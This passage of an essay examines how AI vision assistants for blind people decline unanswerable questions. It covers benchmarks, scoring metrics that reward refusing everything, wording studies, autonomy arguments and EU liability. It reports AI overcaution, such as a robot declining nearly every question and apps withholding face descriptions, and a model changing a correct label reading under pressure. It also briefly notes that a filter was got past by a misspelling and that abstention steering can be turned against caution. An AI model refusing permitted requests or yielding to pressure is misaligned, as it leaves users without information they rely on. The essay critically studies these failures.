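Dr. No's results on MM-UPD depended on why a question was unanswerable. MM-UPD pairs a solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a model passes only if it handles both correctly. Dr. No did best when the question did not fit the image, passing 57.6% of pairs compared with 53.4% for the unchanged model. When the correct option was missing, it passed 30.2%, while the best selectors passed 41.3% and the abstention prompt 37.7%. The prompt also beat Dr. No's steering when none of the options suited the question.

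It matters for medicines when a question leaves out the correct answer. Someone may ask, "Is this the aspirin or the ibuprofen?" while holding a bottle of something else. The photo fits the question and the label is readable, so features that respond to a mismatch between photo and question may not activate.

Dr. No also did worse than the unchanged model on MuSiQue, a text test that requires combining several pieces of evidence. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the features detect problems visible in the question, while MuSiQue's gaps emerge only partway through the reasoning. They also warn that anyone who can steer a model towards abstaining can use the same method to suppress its caution.

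### How refusing everything can look careful

The most extreme case of over-abstention comes from a robot system that Wu and colleagues tested with a detailed prompt about when to abstain. They report that its abstention recall rose from 27.17% to 99.46%. The test had 184 unanswerable and 184 answerable questions, so the system went from abstaining on 50 of the unanswerable questions to abstaining on 183.

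| | Original prompt | Detailed prompt | A system that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 50 of 184 | 183 of 184 | 184 of 184 |
| Answerable questions answered | 146 of 184 | 0 of 184 | 0 of 184 |
| Correct decisions | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 37% | 66% | 67% |

With the detailed prompt, the robot declined 367 of the 368 questions. This made it useless, but its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that are justified, almost doubled. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in Wu and colleagues' main comparison, had an F1 of about 60%, which is lower than a system would score by refusing every question.

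The same problem affects Rep2Act's results on TUBench. He and Chen report that its average F1 of 53.3% was higher than GPT-4o's 52.2%. A model that refused every question would have scored about 65%, more than any model in the comparison.

Developers who choose between training runs by recall or F1 can therefore select the model that refuses most often. They can avoid this by reporting how many answerable questions the model still answers correctly, or by scoring pairs as MM-UPD does, since a model that refuses everything passes no pairs.

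Abstaining too often is also a safety problem at a kerb. If an assistant says "I cannot tell" as often on a clear, empty street as on one with a hidden lane, the phrase gives the user no information about either street. The user may stop asking, or cross whenever they hear it.

### What training for physical safety would need

A useful training set would contain matched scenes that differ only in the decisive evidence. The rooms that Zhang and colleagues built provide a model for this, because the researchers know how much of each hidden object is still visible. For a street, a set could look like this:

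| Scene, always with the question "Is anything coming from the left?" | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| A van is parked beyond the crossing, and the empty left lane is fully visible | Answer |
| The van is parked where it hides the left lane | Abstain |
| The van hides most of the left lane, but a cyclist is coming out from behind it | Warn |

The van must appear in all three scenes. If it appeared only where the model should abstain, the model could learn to abstain whenever it detected a van. The cyclist is there because a model that has learned to abstain when its view is blocked might not mention a hazard it can detect.

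Producing unanswerable questions takes a lot of checking. He and Chen filtered out questions with telltale wording, which left 4,066 that were supposed to be unanswerable. A second model then compared these with the photos and rejected more than three-quarters of them.

Photos taken by blind people are also essential, because they contain the fingers, tilted frames and missing corners that an assistant will encounter. He and Chen's training set includes 1,703 unanswerable questions from VizWiz. They chose questions that at least seven of ten annotators had judged unanswerable, which left out many of the doubtful photos that a model most needs to practice on. Their additional answerable examples came from a set of illustrated school science questions. A model could learn from this mixture to abstain on blurry phone photos and answer when the picture is tidy. He and Chen reduced this risk by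 not training the A or U decision on these examples. It would be better to collect answerable and unanswerable photos, including photos of medicine labels, from the same people and phones, with their consent.

If one kerbside photo in 10,000 shows an open trench, a training set the size of He and Chen's (4,632 examples) would have only a 37% chance of including one. Developers would therefore have to stage or simulate rare hazards such as trenches, silent electric scooters and cars reversing out of driveways. But a training set full of staged hazards makes danger look more common than it is, so they would need to set the thresholds and measure the error rate on scenes where hazards are as common as they are in real life.

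Finally, the training examples should include conversations in which the user pushes for a yes. ChatGPT changed a correct reading of a label when a blind participant asked if it was sure, and examples with one question and one answer cannot train a model to resist that pressure. In some conversations, the user should say "It's quiet, so I can go, can't I?" or "My bus is leaving" while the view stays blocked, and the model should keep abstaining however often they ask. Others should begin the same way but have the user move the phone until the whole road is visible. Without these, the model could learn to keep refusing even after the view clears.

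## What should an assistant say instead, and who decides?

Saying "I cannot tell" avoids a false all-clear, but by itself it gives a person at the kerb no new information. Even when an image doesn't show whether it is safe to cross, it usually contains other facts that would help them decide.

### The parts of a useful refusal

A useful refusal starts by naming any hazard, because the person may need to react before the assistant finishes speaking. It then covers what the camera picked up, what it could not pick up, and what would settle whether the action is safe. It gives no verdict on the action, even a hedged one.

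Suppose a blind woman at a road without signals asks, "Can I cross now?" A poor reply would be, "The road appears to be clear, but I can't guarantee your safety. Please be careful and ask someone nearby." This reply certifies the crossing as safe and then disclaims responsibility for that judgment. It could apply to any street, and it doesn't tell her that a van hides half of this one or that a bike is about to pass.

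A better reply would be "Bike from your right. I can't see left past a parked van. Try further right, away from it." At a normal speaking speed this takes about seven seconds, and she hears about the bike in the first two. She lets it pass, moves along the pavement with her cane and asks again. The assistant replies, "No moving vehicles between the bend on your left and the junction on your right. I can't see past the bend." If she asks, "So it's clear?", it should repeat that it can't see past the bend instead of saying yes. She can then listen and judge whether a car coming round that bend would give her enough warning.

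Suppose a man holds up a bottle and asks, "Is this my blood pressure pill? Can I take it?" A poor reply would be, "I'm unable to give medical advice. Please consult a healthcare professional." That reply leaves out what the label says, which a sighted person would read for themselves.

A better reply would be, "The label reads amlodipine, but I can't see the strength. Could you give the bottle a quarter turn and take another photo?" After the second photo, the assistant adds, "The label reads five milligrams, one tablet a day. I can't tell whether you've taken today's." A user who keeps his tablets in a box with a compartment for each day can check that by touch. If the strength isn't what he expected, he can ring a pharmacist.

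The assistant doesn't warn him that the bottle might contain the wrong tablets. Sighted people seldom check that either, and if he heard the warning every morning, he would stop listening. If he mentions that the tablets feel larger than usual, the warning is worth giving.

The next step an assistant suggests has to address the missing evidence and suit the person. Another photo from the same spot would not show what is behind the van. A sighted pedestrian might step into the road to look around it, so a model trained on sighted people's advice could suggest the same to someone who can't see the traffic.

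Participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted instructions they could follow without sight, such as keeping the phone still and turning the receipt the right way up. The researchers also offer sample replies. One expresses moderate confidence that some fruit is ripe and suggests checking its softness and smell. Another identifies a chocolate cake but tells the user to check the nutritional label for nuts. A blind person can't do that without another photo, so it would be better to ask for a photo of the label.

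The person also has to be able to hear that the assistant has declined. *More Than Just Access* (2026), on how blind and low-vision people use generative AI, points out that sighted users can see when a reply has stalled or failed. It recommends that assistants say so aloud, and that they also say when they have low confidence in an answer. Otherwise a blind user may mistake an error for a trustworthy reply.

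### How wording changes what people do

Most experiments on wording have involved sighted people reading text. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Some also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. In two groups, half of the AI's answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems…").

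| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people became less likely to follow it and more likely to be right. Impersonal wording had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Even the first-person wording only raised people's accuracy to about that of people who had no AI.

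The researchers chose at random which answers would include an expression of doubt, so its presence didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group did almost as well on answers without it (73.6%) as on answers with it (75.7%), so the phrase may have made them warier of the AI in general. That wariness helps when half of the AI's answers are wrong, but with a better assistant it would lead people to reject more good answers. The phrase also made them less keen to use the system.

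Participants were more likely to search the internet themselves after an answer that expressed doubt in the first person (34% against 23%). Someone at a kerb can't do that, so the assistant has to suggest a check that works there, such as listening.

A later experiment found that messages can sound equally unsure but differ in how well they help people tell right actions from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages about where a worker had placed a puzzle piece and rated how likely the placement was to be correct. With a generic message, they rated wrong placements as highly as right ones. With a more detailed message, they rated right placements 17 points out of 100 higher than wrong ones. With a hedged message, the difference was 28 points, about the same as when people could see the board. But in an exploratory group labelled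 "self-hedged", the messages sounded just as unsure as the hedged ones and the difference was only 9 points, smaller than with the detailed messages, which sounded no less confident than the generic ones.

Detail can also mislead. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A pedestrian would probably find "It's clear, because I can see both lanes" more persuasive than "It's clear", even if the assistant had missed a car.

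Contradictions also helped the 15 blind and low-vision people in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, who caught far more errors when they could compare nine AI descriptions of a picture than when they had only one. When they distrusted a single description, it was usually because it lacked detail and sometimes because its wording was tentative. One participant judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although that chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When people had several descriptions, they based more than nine in ten of their doubts on differences between the descriptions.

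Eleven of the 15 participants most liked a summary that listed where the models agreed, where they disagreed, and what only one of them had mentioned. Participants liked phrases such as "moderately supported" less than percentages or the names of the models, and several found the phrases ambiguous. One participant said he could feel whether a medicine bottle was square or round, so he would distrust a model that got the shape wrong. An assistant could mention one such detail so that the user can quickly check its answer.

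This method works better for a medicine bottle than for a road. Comparing descriptions takes time, and the researchers expect it to be difficult with live video. Agreement also gives no information about what the camera missed. If a van hides a car, all nine descriptions may correctly agree that no car is visible.

### Why people stop hearing constant hedges

Suppose an assistant gets one answer in 20 wrong. If it hedges on 90% of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones, a hedged answer is wrong 5.6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% for all its answers, so the user learns almost nothing from the hedge. If it hedges on 80% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones, a hedged answer is wrong 46% of the time, which makes the hedge a useful warning.

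Constant hedging also has a cost for someone who travels by ear, because every spoken caveat covers some of the sound of the traffic.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly people start to ignore hedges. The closest is a study by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, in which 599 people saw an AI's responses to 18 questions. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of them, depending on the group. When it refused two, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four, adding a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance.

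This measures how much people liked the refusals, not whether they paid attention to them. The reasons were also stock phrases saying that the AI had too little relevant information or that its information conflicted, and they didn't suggest what to do next. People might pay attention for longer to a reason that names the parked van, because it would change from street to street.

Nahar and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than right ones. Developers who train models on users' ratings could therefore teach the models to guess. Refusals also did not make people rate the AI's other answers as more accurate, so an assistant's caution may not make users trust it more.

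An assistant can keep hedges rare by varying them with the stakes. *More Than Just Access* proposes a more cautious mode that either the user or the context could switch on for medical, financial and navigation requests. This mode would also make people less likely to carry over trust from casual questions to dangerous ones. But someone who has been chatting about a café menu may ask about the road outside without changing the mode, so the assistant shouldn't depend on the user to switch.

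### The case against refusing

Blind and sighted adults cross roads and take medicines every day without anyone certifying that it is safe, and sighted people are free to take chances. Jacobus tenBroek, a blind legal scholar and the first president of the US National Federation of the Blind, argued in *The Right to Live in the World* (1966) that disabled people have a right to be out in public, and that courts should not treat a blind person as careless for walking down a street. In 1972 Robert Perske, who campaigned for people with intellectual disabilities, wrote of the "dignity of risk", arguing that protecting people from every danger also takes away experiences that make up an ordinary life.

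On this view, a developer should not decide how much danger a blind pedestrian should accept. How to weigh mistakes depends on how bad a collision is compared with a wait, and people differ about that. Someone who has been late for work three times this month may reasonably accept more risk than someone out for a stroll. A company that sets one threshold for everyone takes away a choice that mobility teachers leave to their students.

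Refusals can also withhold information a sighted person would get at a glance. The best-known dispute is about faces. In July 2023 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had restricted what the AI in Be My Eyes could say about people's faces because of concerns about privacy and facial recognition. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user who had been testing it, objected to losing information that sighted people get by looking.

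The restrictions that followed were uneven. In the diary study, the app repeatedly refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, but described two others' own appearance to them. A third participant accidentally got past the filter by misspelling a request. The app also read one man a letter containing his salary details but refused to read another man's envelope. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call such refusals "artificial barriers", since blind people may find it hard to get the same information in private from anyone else. One man in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* had learned to tell an AI app that he was blind, because it would otherwise avoid describing people.

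Telling users to ask someone else can also cause problems. When ChatGPT suggested that one woman in that study check a sign or ask someone nearby, she wondered whether a blind person "might feel dismissed when the AI tells them to ask someone else". She added that people are reluctant to let others know they can't see. There may also be nobody around. In the survey by Silverman and colleagues, people with disabilities clearly preferred dealing with a human when privacy was at stake, so some would welcome the suggestion. Others may not want a stranger to read their prescription. The assistant can suggest asking a person as one option, but it shouldn't assume that the user has someone to ask or wants to ask them.

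These objections are decisive against an assistant that refuses to read a label or describe a street, but weaker against one that declines to call a crossing safe. The model could often have identified faces, but the company stopped it to protect the people in the picture. At the kerb, the model lacks the evidence to answer. Respecting the pedestrian's right to take risks would mean giving her an honest estimate of the danger and letting her choose. But no vision assistant described here can distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, so calling the crossing "safe" would hide the risk she needs to weigh. A man in the ChatGPT study said he would rather have "no information at all than misleading information".

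Declining to certify becomes paternalistic if the assistant withholds useful information for the user's own good. If a developer ever had a well-tested estimate of the risk at a particular crossing, the assistant should give it to anyone who asked, even if the risk was higher than the developer would accept.

The user can also help find the answer. Zandi and colleagues describe a study that compared video of blind people travelling with a guide dog and with a remotely operated robot dog. In both cases, the traveller and the guide worked out the way together. An assistant that reports the van and the bike gives the pedestrian details she can combine with what she hears, which a bare "yes" or "no" does not.

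### When a description amounts to a verdict

The usual answer to the autonomy argument is that an assistant can describe what it sees without certifying that an action is safe. This is true of the van, the bike and the label. It is less convincing when a pedestrian asks whether they can cross and the assistant replies, "No vehicles in view." The pedestrian is likely to step out, just as someone might eat the cheese after hearing that it has no visible mould. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites research in which blind people sometimes treated AI as more authoritative than it is, which would make them more likely to act on such descriptions.

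It helps if the assistant says what it can't see. A listener who hears only "nothing coming" can't tell whether the camera covered the whole road or half of it. She can if the assistant says "nothing coming from the right, but I can't see left," and she then knows which side most needs her attention.

But this doesn't help when the model overlooks a car in plain view. It could even make the mistake more persuasive, because a precise description sounds careful. If people will act on "no moving vehicles as far as the bend" as they would on "you can cross", the developer has to test it just as thoroughly. The second crossing reply above is therefore acceptable only from an assistant that has passed such a test, and no published result comes close to showing that a current vision assistant would pass.

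Until one does, an assistant could report the vehicles it detects but never report that there are none. Its silence, like a guide dog's obedience, would then not count as proof of a clear road. But listeners draw conclusions from omissions. If the assistant describes the lanes, the kerb and the parked van but mentions no cars, the pedestrian may assume there aren't any. She needs to know before she sets out that it sometimes misses vehicles, and it should remind her if she asks about traffic.

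An assistant can more easily describe a scene without certifying that it is safe when the person has another way to check. Someone who hears "The tiles by the door look dry" may walk into the bathroom as a result, but they can test the floor with one foot. Describing without certifying is hardest when the person has no other evidence. Someone who recently lost their sight and has had no mobility training could take almost any remark about traffic as permission to cross.

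### What disclaimers achieve in law

Companies that run these services, such as Aira, state in their terms that users are responsible for their own safety. In the European Union, such terms have limited force. The Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude or limit this liability by contract.

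A disclaimer can still affect the outcome. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the maker presented it and what the instructions said. But they must also consider its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. The directive's preamble adds that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company that advertised an assistant to blind people for use on the street would therefore struggle to rely on a clause telling them not to use it there. A warning that screen readers can't read would probably help the company even less.

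Courts can also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A company might argue that a blind user was careless to rely on an app when crossing. TenBroek's argument would apply here, because a court that considered it careless for a blind person to cross alone would leave blind users with less protection than sighted users.

It is less certain whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive likewise doesn't treat information as a product. A company could argue that its assistant only supplies information, while an injured user would reply that the product is the software that produced the answer. Courts have not yet settled this.

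The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance, though probably not for most vision assistants. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing, but not helping someone cross a road. An assistant could still count as high-risk if other EU rules, such as those on medical devices, required an outside body to assess it. Even then, Article 14 is written for staff whom an organisation assigns to oversee a system, which is a poor fit for a blind person using an app at home. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

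Liability gives makers a reason to build assistants that refuse too often. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not half an hour spent waiting at a kerb. A maker may have to pay for the harm from a false all-clear, *H*, while the user bears the loss from a needless refusal, *D*. If the maker counts *D* as zero, the threshold *D*/(*D* + *H*) is also zero, so its assistant should never certify anything. The same reasoning discourages the maker from letting the assistant describe traffic or read medicine labels. A user who then crosses without help and is hit by a car would find it hard to prove that the refusal was the cause.

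However, a maker could still be liable if its app refuses everything. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to prevent it. An app sold as a hazard warning system could be defective if it refused to discuss the road and never mentioned the bike.

Commercial pressure pushes makers the other way, since people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment preferred a wrong answer to none. Neither pressure gives makers a reason to build an assistant that reports the bike, explains that its view is blocked and suggests where to stand. Safety standards could give them one, because courts have to take relevant product safety requirements into account. If those requirements set out what an assistant must tell a user when it declines, a maker that followed them would have a better defence than one whose assistant simply refused.
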